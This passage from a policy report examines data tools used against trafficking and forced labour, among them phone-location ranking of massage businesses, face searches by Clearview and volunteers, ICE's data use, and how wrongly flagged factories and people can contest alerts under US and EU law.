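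Records can outlast the websites they came from. The oldest advertisements in Freeman's database were more than four and a half years old when collection ended in February 2025. IDTraffickers was published in 2023, five years after Backpage closed, and uses advertisements from 2015 and 2016.

Investigators have good reasons to keep old advertisements. A victim may not go to the police until years after she escapes, by which time the site has deleted the advertisements or closed. Archived copies can support her account of where her trafficker took her, and may show that he advertised other women with the same phone number. Researchers need archives too. Lugo-Graulich's team, for example, used them to test signs of trafficking against closed cases. But an archive can serve these purposes without every officer being able to search all of it at any time.

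### Finding massage businesses from phone locations

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Shomali, Freeman and colleagues (2026) used advertisements to label data on the movements of mobile phones. They wanted to help police decide which massage businesses to inspect.

1. They obtained weekly location summaries for 2024 from the data company Advan, covering 19,567 American businesses with "massage" or "spa" in their names. The summaries show how many phones visited in each hour, how long they stayed, and which neighbourhoods their owners came from.
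2. They looked for the businesses' phone numbers in advertisements on an adult services site and found 920 matches. Each week in which one of these businesses advertised counted as positive, which gave 18,903 positive weeks. Weeks from businesses that never matched were unlabelled.
3. They calculated 28 features for each week, such as the share of evening visits and how much the number of visits varied from week to week.
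4. They trained random forests in 50 rounds of positive-unlabelled learning and averaged the scores.
5. They ranked the businesses by their highest weekly score.

The label is a proxy for selling sex rather than coercion. Shomali and colleagues say they cannot distinguish trafficking from voluntary sex work, and that someone else may have posted an advertisement without the business knowing.

In one test, the researchers hid a fifth of the positive weeks among the unlabelled ones. The model scored a hidden week above a random unlabelled week 97% of the time. However, it had trained on other weeks from the same businesses, so it may partly have recognised the businesses. When the researchers held back whole businesses from training, the equivalent figure was 83%.

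The features may help explain this gap. The size of the surrounding census area and the county's political leaning accounted for 35% of the model's performance, although high- and low-scoring weeks did not differ on them overall. Shomali and colleagues think these features help the model adjust to different settings. But they also stay the same from week to week, so the model could use them to help identify a location.

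The second test is closer to what an inspector would face. Each round ranked a pool of about 170 businesses known to have advertised and 16,000 other businesses. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Share inspected | Businesses inspected | Known advertisers found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 29 (17%) | 2 |
| 5% | 810 | 69 (41%) | 9 |
| 10% | 1,620 | 90 (53%) | 17 |
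| 20% | 3,230 | 116 (68%) | 34 |

Inspectors who visited the top 10% would find about five times as many known advertisers as they would by picking businesses at random. They would also visit more than 1,500 businesses with no known link to sex advertisements. An unknown number of these may sell sex without advertising it on that site.

High-scoring businesses had a steadier flow of customers, more evening visits, fewer visits longer than an hour and more customers from nearby. A lawful parlour that offers half-hour massages to local people after work could show the same pattern, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

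The data also cover many people who never had a massage. Advan counts any phone within the outline of the premises, however briefly it stays. Even in the lowest-scoring tenth of weeks, 66% of visits lasted under five minutes. Some of these visitors may have been delivery drivers, or passers-by whose recorded location was slightly wrong. The features also do not separate workers from customers. A worker who had to sleep on the premises, as can happen in forced labour, might look like a very local visitor.

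Advan works out where visitors live by finding the building where each phone is usually kept overnight. Its customers see only totals for areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. Shomali and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and say that police use would require oversight and privacy safeguards. Their precautions keep the researchers from identifying visitors, but the underlying location records still exist.

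### Face searches by volunteers and police

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists. It can connect a sex advertisement posted under a false name to a social media profile or a police photograph.

The Intercept's *The Online Christian Counterinsurgency Against Sex Workers* (2023) describes Skull Games, an American group whose volunteers compete to identify women in escort advertisements. They earn 15 points for finding a woman's school diploma or ultrasound scan, and 300 for finding the same tattoo on several women. However, tattoos were an unreliable sign of trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's study. The group recommended the public face-search sites PimEyes and FaceCheck.id, and one volunteer used PimEyes to find a sex worker's driving licence.

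Some volunteers are police officers. In a training session, one participant said some of the officers had permission to use their departments' access to Spotlight, the search tool for finding trafficked children, and to Clearview AI, a face recognition service. The group's president, Jeff Tiegs, denied that volunteers had used Clearview heavily at an earlier event.

The group passes its findings to police. Tiegs considers all sex work to be trafficking, so volunteers could still report a woman who works independently. He said police had received "a couple hundred" leads, but he did not know how many had resulted in a trafficker's prosecution. The Intercept's account is good evidence that a private group searched for women's identities and gave them to police, but it does not establish how many women police arrested as a result.

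US immigration authorities have also widened their use of Clearview. In a 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged using it to investigate child exploitation, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*. In September 2025, a $3.75 million Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) contract extended that use to investigating assaults on officers, 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Face Recognition* reports. Earlier records show that ICE's use was never firmly limited to the official purpose. The agency bought its first accounts in 2019 and soon also used them to investigate identity theft, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

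During a large immigration operation in Minnesota, agents searched Clearview for a protester, Isaac Sant, and got at least a dozen other pictures. Sant's lawyer says that some showed a stranger with his pregnant wife and young daughter, and that these pictures are now linked to Sant in DHS databases (FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos*). The agents did not explain in their reports why they ran the search.

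### Immigration enforcement

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of ICE that investigates trafficking, has also long done immigration work. Levinson-Waldman (2023), in *A Realignment for Homeland Security Investigations*, criticised it for routine immigration enforcement. According to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*, HSI and ICE's deportation branch use the same case-management system, built by the software company Palantir. This does not prove that deportation officers have used trafficking victims' files, because a shared system can still restrict who sees them.

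The evidence is stronger for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database that can include addresses, phone records and household members. The company says its products support investigations into crimes such as trafficking and child exploitation (LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE* (2026)). But ICE documents list "CLEAR" as a source of addresses for ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps people ICE may deport. Two DHS sources told 404 Media they believed this was the Thomson Reuters product (404 Media's *How Thomson Reuters Powers ICE and Palantir*).

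Trafficking was also one of the official reasons for giving federal agents access to Flock Safety's number-plate cameras. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, the company's chief executive, Langley (2025), said pilots with HSI and the customs agency CBP were meant to combat trafficking and fentanyl distribution. CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, and one police department had not realised it was sharing its data (404 Media, *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*). An Illinois state audit found CBP's access broke state law, according to The Record. Flock paused the pilots in August 2025.

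The number of cameras does not show how many of CBP's searches concerned immigration. But local police had separately looked up number plates for ICE, so immigration authorities could obtain Flock data without a trafficking pilot.

ICE says it visits children who arrived without their parents to look for signs of abuse or trafficking. The Guardian's *ICE Hires Firm Accused of ‘Torture’ to Track Down Undocumented Children* reports that an internal document shows ICE also aimed to deport the children or bring criminal cases against them or their sponsors. DHS denies targeting children. Thomson Reuters has a $25 million-a-year contract to supply ICE with data, partly to identify unaccompanied minors. The company told WIRED that the work could include vetting sponsors for the children's safety, while the contract document mentions voter fraud, immigration fraud and national security.

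DHS also diverted thousands of agents from their normal duties to immigration work. Some who investigated sexual crimes against children spent weeks at a time on immigration arrests (Nehamas, Keller and colleagues, *Homeland Security Missions Falter Amid Focus on Deportations*). The department's inspector general found that HSI's immigration work had grown by over 800%, or more than 1.7 million hours (NBC Palm Springs, 2026), which is equivalent to roughly 850 full-time jobs.

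The inspector general's report concerned fentanyl, so it does not show how much trafficking work suffered. HSI's criminal arrests rose by 41%, to more than 46,000, partly because of smuggling and trafficking cases, according to New York Times figures reposted by adamfoxie (2025). But about 12,000 arrests had no crime type, and arrests can rise while long investigations stall. Latin Times (2025) reports that officials defend the changes by arguing that immigration enforcement helps to fight crime.

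It is reasonable to fear that immigration officers will search stored sex advertisements for people to deport, because the advertisements contain phone numbers and locations and many of the advertisers are migrants. None of these reports describes such a search. ICE has also bought smartphone location data, according to The Nation (2026), so it could try to rank massage businesses as Shomali and colleagues did. The data could also be stolen. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* warns that ICE's combined records are a valuable target for foreign governments.

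### Monitoring workers to protect them

Tools meant to protect workers can also collect data at the workplace. Digital time clocks can reveal excessive overtime, cameras on fishing vessels may record violence, and phone surveys let workers report withheld wages.

Suppose a clothing brand asks a factory to give its migrant workers an app that records their hours and location. The brand wants to check that they get days off and can leave the site. A manager who can see the raw data also learns who takes long breaks and who spent Sunday afternoon at a union office. If the app accepts anonymous complaints and only three people work the night shift, the manager can easily guess who complained about that shift.

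Monitoring can become part of the abuse if, for example, managers use cameras to keep workers from leaving. The brand could reduce the risk by switching off location tracking outside working hours, sending complaints to an independent organisation, and giving managers only the records they need for payroll.

### What each safeguard prevents

A purpose limit states what users may do with the data. Thomson Reuters forbids customers to use CLEAR to find undocumented immigrants who have not committed crimes, according to an internal message that 404 Media cites. The company can cut off a customer who breaks this rule, but only if it discovers the misuse and is willing to lose the income. Illinois had a legal limit, and CBP still got access. Limits work better when the software enforces them, for example by requiring a case number that a supervisor has approved. Flock says it rejects searches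 containing words such as "immigration" or "ICE" (KVIA), but an officer can get around this by typing a different reason.

Access logs record who searched for what, but somebody has to read them. They helped reveal the extent of CBP's searches, but only after the searches had taken place. According to KVIA, a police chief admitted using Flock to track an ex-girlfriend 228 times. Internal review at DHS weakened in March 2025, when the department told nearly all staff at three oversight offices that it was abolishing their jobs (WOLA's *Denouncing into the Void*).

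Deletion is the only one of these safeguards that protects people from a future government or owner with different aims. But it does not remove copies that others have already made, and it can destroy evidence that a victim needs later. A compromise would be to move advertisements out of the everyday search system after a year or two and require a court order to search the archive. A victim could still ask police to look for her own advertisements.

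Hashing gives limited protection. A perceptual hash doesn't show a face, but anyone who has the original picture can compute its hash and check whether it is in the database. Phone numbers are even easier to recover because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer can hash them all and compare the results unless the database owner adds a secret key. Disguising the numbers, as Freeman's team did in its public sample, avoids this problem, but distinctive wording may still lead to another copy of the text that includes the number.

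Synthetic advertisements written by a language model can keep real people's details out of a public test set if the model does not repeat text it has seen. They are useful for checking that software runs properly, but they cannot help police find a particular victim. Tests on them, like the one for T-Net, are also poor evidence of a tool's accuracy.

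## Who answers for a wrong flag

A wrong flag on a supplier or a person usually passes through the data provider, the vendor that built the model, the client that bought it and sometimes a public authority. Any of them could catch the mistake, but each may assume that another has checked. The flagged party often hears only from the last organisation in the chain, if at all.

### A wrong flag on a factory

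In the earlier hypothetical, screening software linked the Vietnamese factory Lotus Garments to Jinhe Spinning, a Chinese mill on the US blacklist. Suppose the yarn came instead from an innocent mill whose name is spelled the same way.

| Step | Who could catch the error | Who bears the cost | What Lotus can learn or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shipping record gives only the name "Jinhe" | The exporter, by adding a registration number | Nobody yet | Nothing, because it has not seen the record |
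| The vendor matches the name to the blacklist | An analyst, by checking the address or the Chinese characters | Lotus, if buyers avoid it | Whatever the vendor agrees to tell it |
| An American brand receives the alert | The brand, by asking for yarn invoices | Lotus, if the brand cancels its order | Whatever its contract with the brand provides |
| US customs (CBP) stops the shirts | An officer who reviews the documents | The importer, and Lotus if it goes unpaid | It can send documents, but the importer runs the case |

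The brand is probably best placed to find the mistake, since it can ask Lotus where the yarn came from. But buying shirts elsewhere may be cheaper, and then Lotus may never learn why it lost the order.

If CBP stops the shirts, the importer may lose sales and have to pay for lawyers and storage. King & Spalding's *Heightened Risks to Companies from Spread of Forced Labor Import Bans* (2026) cites an estimate of over $800,000 for a single detention, but the estimate comes from Oritain, a company that sells origin tests.

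An importer may also have to explain a vendor's error to CBP. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the records that help satisfy the agency include a supply-chain screening, by Sayari, Altana or a similar tool, that shows no unexplained red flags.

### What an American importer has to prove

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can detain goods, which means holding them while it decides whether to let them in, or exclude them, which means refusing entry. A protest is a formal objection to an exclusion. According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), CBP's June 2026 guidance gives importers different options depending on how sure CBP is that the goods are linked to Xinjiang or a blacklisted company.

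- If CBP only suspects a link, it may detain or exclude the goods. After a detention notice, the importer has 30 days to dispute the link or prove that there was no forced labour.
- If CBP has determined that the goods came directly from Xinjiang or a blacklisted company, it excludes them. The importer can export them, destroy them, or protest within 180 days.

The brand that bought Lotus's shirts would dispute the link. It would need records that follow the yarn from the innocent Jinhe to the fabric mill and on to Lotus. Sworn statements, untranslated documents and redacted records are unlikely to satisfy CBP, according to McAllister and colleagues. If the fabric mill refuses to reveal its purchases, the importer could lose even though the flag was wrong.

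Steptoe reports that importers have won every release so far by showing that their goods had no tie to Xinjiang or a blacklisted company. No importer has yet accepted the tie and proved that there was no forced labour. So if CBP judged the documents correctly, the 6.5% of stopped shipments that it released in fiscal 2025 were wrong flags. The true share of wrong flags could be higher, because some importers with lawful goods may have given up.

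In cases the Uyghur Act doesn't cover, CBP holds a suspected producer's goods through a withhold release order. If it has probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion, it can issue a "finding" and seize the goods.

### What a European authority has to prove

The EU Forced Labour Regulation will apply from 14 December 2027 to all products, including those made inside the EU. The authority bears the burden of establishing that someone used forced labour, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The procedure has several steps:

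1. The authority looks for a "substantiated concern", a reasonable indication from verifiable facts that forced labour is likely. It normally asks the company what it has done about the risk and gives it 30 working days to answer.
2. If the concern remains, the authority opens an investigation and tells the company within three working days. The company then has 30 to 60 working days to provide any information requested.
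3. The authority tries to finish within nine months. If it cannot establish forced labour, it closes the case. Otherwise, it bans the product and orders the company to withdraw and dispose of it.
4. The company can request a review at any time if it has substantial new information. The authority must decide within 30 working days.

A vendor's alert about Lotus would probably not count as a substantiated concern until someone had checked which Jinhe made the yarn. The shirts could stay on sale during an investigation, so a wrong flag would be much less harmful than in the United States, but goods that were made with forced labour could stay on sale too.

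The European Commission investigates suspected forced labour outside the EU. It can inspect a foreign factory only if the companies concerned consent and the country's government does not object. If a company or government withholds information without a good reason, the regulation allows the Commission to decide based on "any other facts available".

The guidelines the Commission published in June 2026 are not binding. According to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026), authorities must provide "credible evidence" of forced labour, and companies face penalties only if they disobey a decision. Steptoe writes that a company's failure to cooperate is in principle sufficient evidence of a violation, whereas Linklaters writes that authorities must combine it with other facts. The regulation's wording fits Linklaters' reading better. The difference could matter to a small supplier that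 misses a deadline because it does not understand the request.

The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Joint civil society and trade union letter on the Forced Labour Portal* (2026) welcomes the guidelines, partly because they exclude social audits carried out while managers watch or threaten workers. It also warns authorities against using the ILO's indicators as a checklist.

The Commission also launched the Forced Labour Single Portal, with guidance and contact details for national authorities. In July 2026 the portal still lacked a database of high-risk regions and products that was due in June, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026). The public database must not name companies, so it cannot wrongly list Lotus, but a vendor could still wrongly flag Lotus by combining the database's regional ratings with a mistaken supplier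 link. The portal's channel for reporting suspected cases will open when the ban begins, according to the European Commission.

| Rule | What the authority needs | What the company has to do | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur Act, suspected link | Suspicion of a link | Show that there is no link, or prove that there was no forced labour | 30 days after a detention notice |
| Uyghur Act, direct link | A determination that the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company | Protest with evidence, export or destroy the goods | 180 days |
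| US withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion of forced labour | Show that the order does not cover the goods or that there was no forced labour | Three months |
| US finding | Probable cause | Contest the seizure with evidence | Usually 30 days |
| EU regulation | Credible evidence of forced labour | Answer requests for information | 30 to 60 working days |

Britain has not yet decided who would bear the burden of proof. In November 2026, the government indicated that it would require companies to check their supply chains for forced labour, according to UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). The chair of the parliamentary committee that had pressed for the change also wants a timetable, a properly funded regulator and powers to remove goods from sale.

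Other countries are adopting import bans quickly, partly because of American tariffs. King & Spalding counts at least 49 countries and jurisdictions with current or future bans. If their customs agencies or importers buy data from the same few vendors, one wrong match could cause problems for a factory in many markets at once.

### When a factory can defend itself

The American review procedures are for importers. Lotus can supply evidence, but if the importer decides to send the shirts elsewhere, Lotus has no obvious way to continue the case.

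European law is less clear. A decision to ban a product must include details of its suppliers and, where appropriate, the production site. "Economic operators" can ask for a review, and the regulation defines them as those who sell products in the EU or export them. A factory that only sells to an importer seems to fall outside this definition, although Linklaters includes product suppliers among the businesses covered. The regulation guarantees that decisions by national authorities can be challenged in court. To challenge a Commission decision, Lotus would have to rely on the general EU rule that lets a company sue if a decision concerns it directly and individually.

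Workers have even fewer rights to object under the EU's forced labour regulation. Anyone can report suspected forced labour and learn how the authority assessed the report, but a worker who loses a job because of a mistaken ban has no right to a review.

Companies on a US government blacklist can sometimes sue. The first dispute over the Uyghur Act to reach a federal court concerned Ninestar, a Chinese printer manufacturer, according to *The Future of Forced Labor*. Ninestar asked the court to suspend its blacklisting. In February 2024, the court refused because it thought Ninestar was unlikely to win, according to JD Supra. It also held that the government needs only "reasonable cause" to put a company on the list.

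Getting off the list is much harder. The US government blacklisted Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, in 2023. The public notice did not mention the evidence, but officials later told Camel that they had relied on a report by Sheffield Hallam University and a 2017 post from a county government in Xinjiang. The post named Camel as one of several companies that received workers at a "handover ceremony". Camel submitted staff lists and sworn statements to show that it had not used the labour programme. Officials refused to remove Camel from the list, citing other public information from 2023 and 2024.

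In August 2026, Judge Wang (2026) sent *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America* back to the officials because they had not applied the right standard. This was only a partial success for Camel, because the right standard is stricter and requires a company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the criteria for listing. Wang reasoned that clearing a whole company should not be easier than clearing one of its shipments. Camel stays on the list in the meantime.

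The ruling follows the logic of the Act, but it makes a wrong listing much easier to impose than to reverse. It also requires a company to prove that forced labour is absent, which developers of detection systems have rarely managed to do.

Kingtom, an aluminium factory in the Dominican Republic, had more success. In December 2024, CBP announced a finding that Kingtom used forced labour, but gave almost no explanation beyond the wording of the law. In *Kingtom Aluminio S.R.L. v. United States* (2025), Judge Reif cancelled the finding and gave CBP 90 days to explain or reconsider it. The US Court of International Trade then refused the government's request to change this ruling. The decision established that CBP had to give reasons, but it did not clear Kingtom of using forced labour.

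Companies can also sue over published allegations. The Hong Kong clothing manufacturer Smart Shirts sued Sheffield Hallam University for libel in London over a 2023 report that linked the company to forced labour. In December 2024, a judge made a preliminary ruling on what the report's words meant and found them defamatory. The ruling did not decide whether they were true, so the university could still defend them.

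All four disputes concerned government decisions or academic research. No court appears to have ruled on a forced-labour alert from a screening vendor.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

In *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), legal scholar Galit Sarfaty argues that vendors now help interpret the law. Under international standards, companies should look for and address harm to people in their supply chains, but the vendor's software determines what counts as a risk, how severe it is and which risks come first. Sarfaty studied the vendors Sayari and Assent, and interviewed technology firms, consultants and human rights advocates. She warns that relying on vendors' private models lets companies decide public questions and reduces the role of workers and others affected.

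The usual answer is that companies keep the legal duty whichever software they buy. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, notes that US Customs and Border Protection treats checking supply chains as an essential part of an importer's duty of "reasonable care". Under the EU regulation, a company cannot sell a product made with forced labour, even if its screening programme is excellent (Steptoe, 2026).

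The reply is correct but does not answer Sarfaty's point, because a company can be fully responsible in law and still let a vendor make most of the decisions. If the vendor counts a shared industrial zone as a risk but ignores recruitment fees, the company may spend its audit budget on Lotus and miss workers elsewhere who are in debt to a recruiter. If CBP expects importers to explain red flags, the vendor's choices also affect how the government applies the law.

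A company could keep more control by asking the vendor to explain its criteria, adding risks that workers identify, and recording why it accepted or rejected each serious alert. Small importers may not have the staff to do this.

### A wrong flag on a person

Suppose a Colombian woman works independently in Berlin. Her phone number once belonged to someone in a trafficking case, so a police search tool groups her advertisements with that person's and marks hers as suspect. Officers visit her and then contact the immigration office.

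The advertising site had no reason to doubt the phone number. The vendor could have noticed that the two sets of advertisements were two years apart and shared only that number. The police could have asked the phone company when the number changed hands, and the immigration office could have asked the police what evidence they had. Yet the woman is harmed most, since she may lose clients, her home or her right to stay, and may not even know that software was involved.

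The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes tools that help police profile people during an investigation or assess whether someone may become a victim of crime. It also includes tools that assess whether a migrant poses a risk, such as irregular migration. Software that screens only companies or shipments is not on the list.

Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and state how accurate the systems are. Authorities have to assign trained people to oversee them. A person can ask for an explanation of how a system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, but other laws can restrict this right. The EU register lists police and migration systems in a section that the public cannot see.

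The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and migration. Systems that public authorities were already using before the start date have until August 2030 to comply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using a profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

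The woman in Berlin also has data-protection rights under a separate EU directive on police data. She can ask what the police hold about her and have errors corrected. The police can refuse to answer if doing so would harm an investigation, but she can then ask the data-protection authority to check for her. The directive also restricts decisions that software makes alone. This may not help her, because an officer looked at the flag before the visit, even if only for a few seconds.

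The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private vendors, banks and websites. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A vendor whose score led a bank to close someone's account might therefore have to answer directly for the score. The ruling did not concern police tools.

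### What a person can do in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act or the GDPR. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents, but not most other migrants, see and correct many federal records. Agencies can exempt law enforcement files.

People whom local police arrest without good reason can sue for a violation of their constitutional rights, but officers are often immune unless earlier rulings clearly forbade what they did. Suing individual federal officers is even harder. But a successful claim can change how police use software. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match, received $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, and the police agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition alone.

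The 2021 Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* involved an error much like the Jinhe mix-up. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names and marked thousands of customers as possible matches to a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The court allowed damages for 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses. Another 6,332 could not claim damages for the false flag because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone.

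That case relied on a law about reports used for purposes such as credit and employment, which would not usually cover a police search tool. A bank that reports a customer's suspicious transaction to the government is not allowed to tell the customer, and federal law protects the bank from being sued over the report.

### Which remedies would help

Reform proposals generally try to give the flagged party more information and more ways to object. Global Rights Compliance, for example, has asked the European Commission for clearer safeguards for companies as well as protection for victims and witnesses.

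Notice would help Lotus most if it came before the brand cancelled its order. But early notice could let an abusive factory coach its workers or hide records, which is why the EU regulation lets authorities skip the initial request for information. A brand could investigate quietly if it suspected abuse inside the factory, and ask Lotus immediately if the only question was which mill made the yarn. Notifying individuals is more dangerous because a trafficker might read the message, so police should not send notices automatically.

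Notices would be much more useful if they included reasons, which take little effort to provide. Lotus can't respond to "high risk", but if it is told "your yarn may come from Jinhe Spinning in Xinjiang", it can send the right invoice. The Kingtom case shows that a court can require the government to explain itself without first deciding the facts. Authorities could disclose a company match while withholding the name of a worker who complained.

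An appeal should be decided soon enough to save the order, by a reviewer who did not produce the flag. The factory itself should be able to appeal, because the importer can often switch suppliers instead. A factory that wins should be able to have the correction sent to every client who received the alert. Otherwise, it might have to prove its case to each buyer separately.

Brands and police forces could use published error rates to judge how much checking an alert needs, although the rates would not clear anyone. Vendors should report them separately for name matches, inferred links and scores for people, since a tool with a good overall rate could still have a very poor one for common names. A vendor could choose easy cases for the test sample unless an independent auditor picks it.

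Rules for vendor liability are harder to design. Lotus usually has no contract with the vendor, and the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, do not compensate businesses for lost orders. The European Commission also withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. If vendors had to pay for every wrong flag but not for missed cases, they could protect themselves by reporting fewer real abuses. Expensive lawsuits could also discourage researchers from publishing well-founded allegations.

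A narrower rule would make a vendor liable if it ignored a reasonable standard of checking or failed to correct an error after receiving good evidence. The vendor would not have to pay merely because two mills had the same name, but it could if Lotus sent proof of the yarn's origin and the alert was still there six months later.
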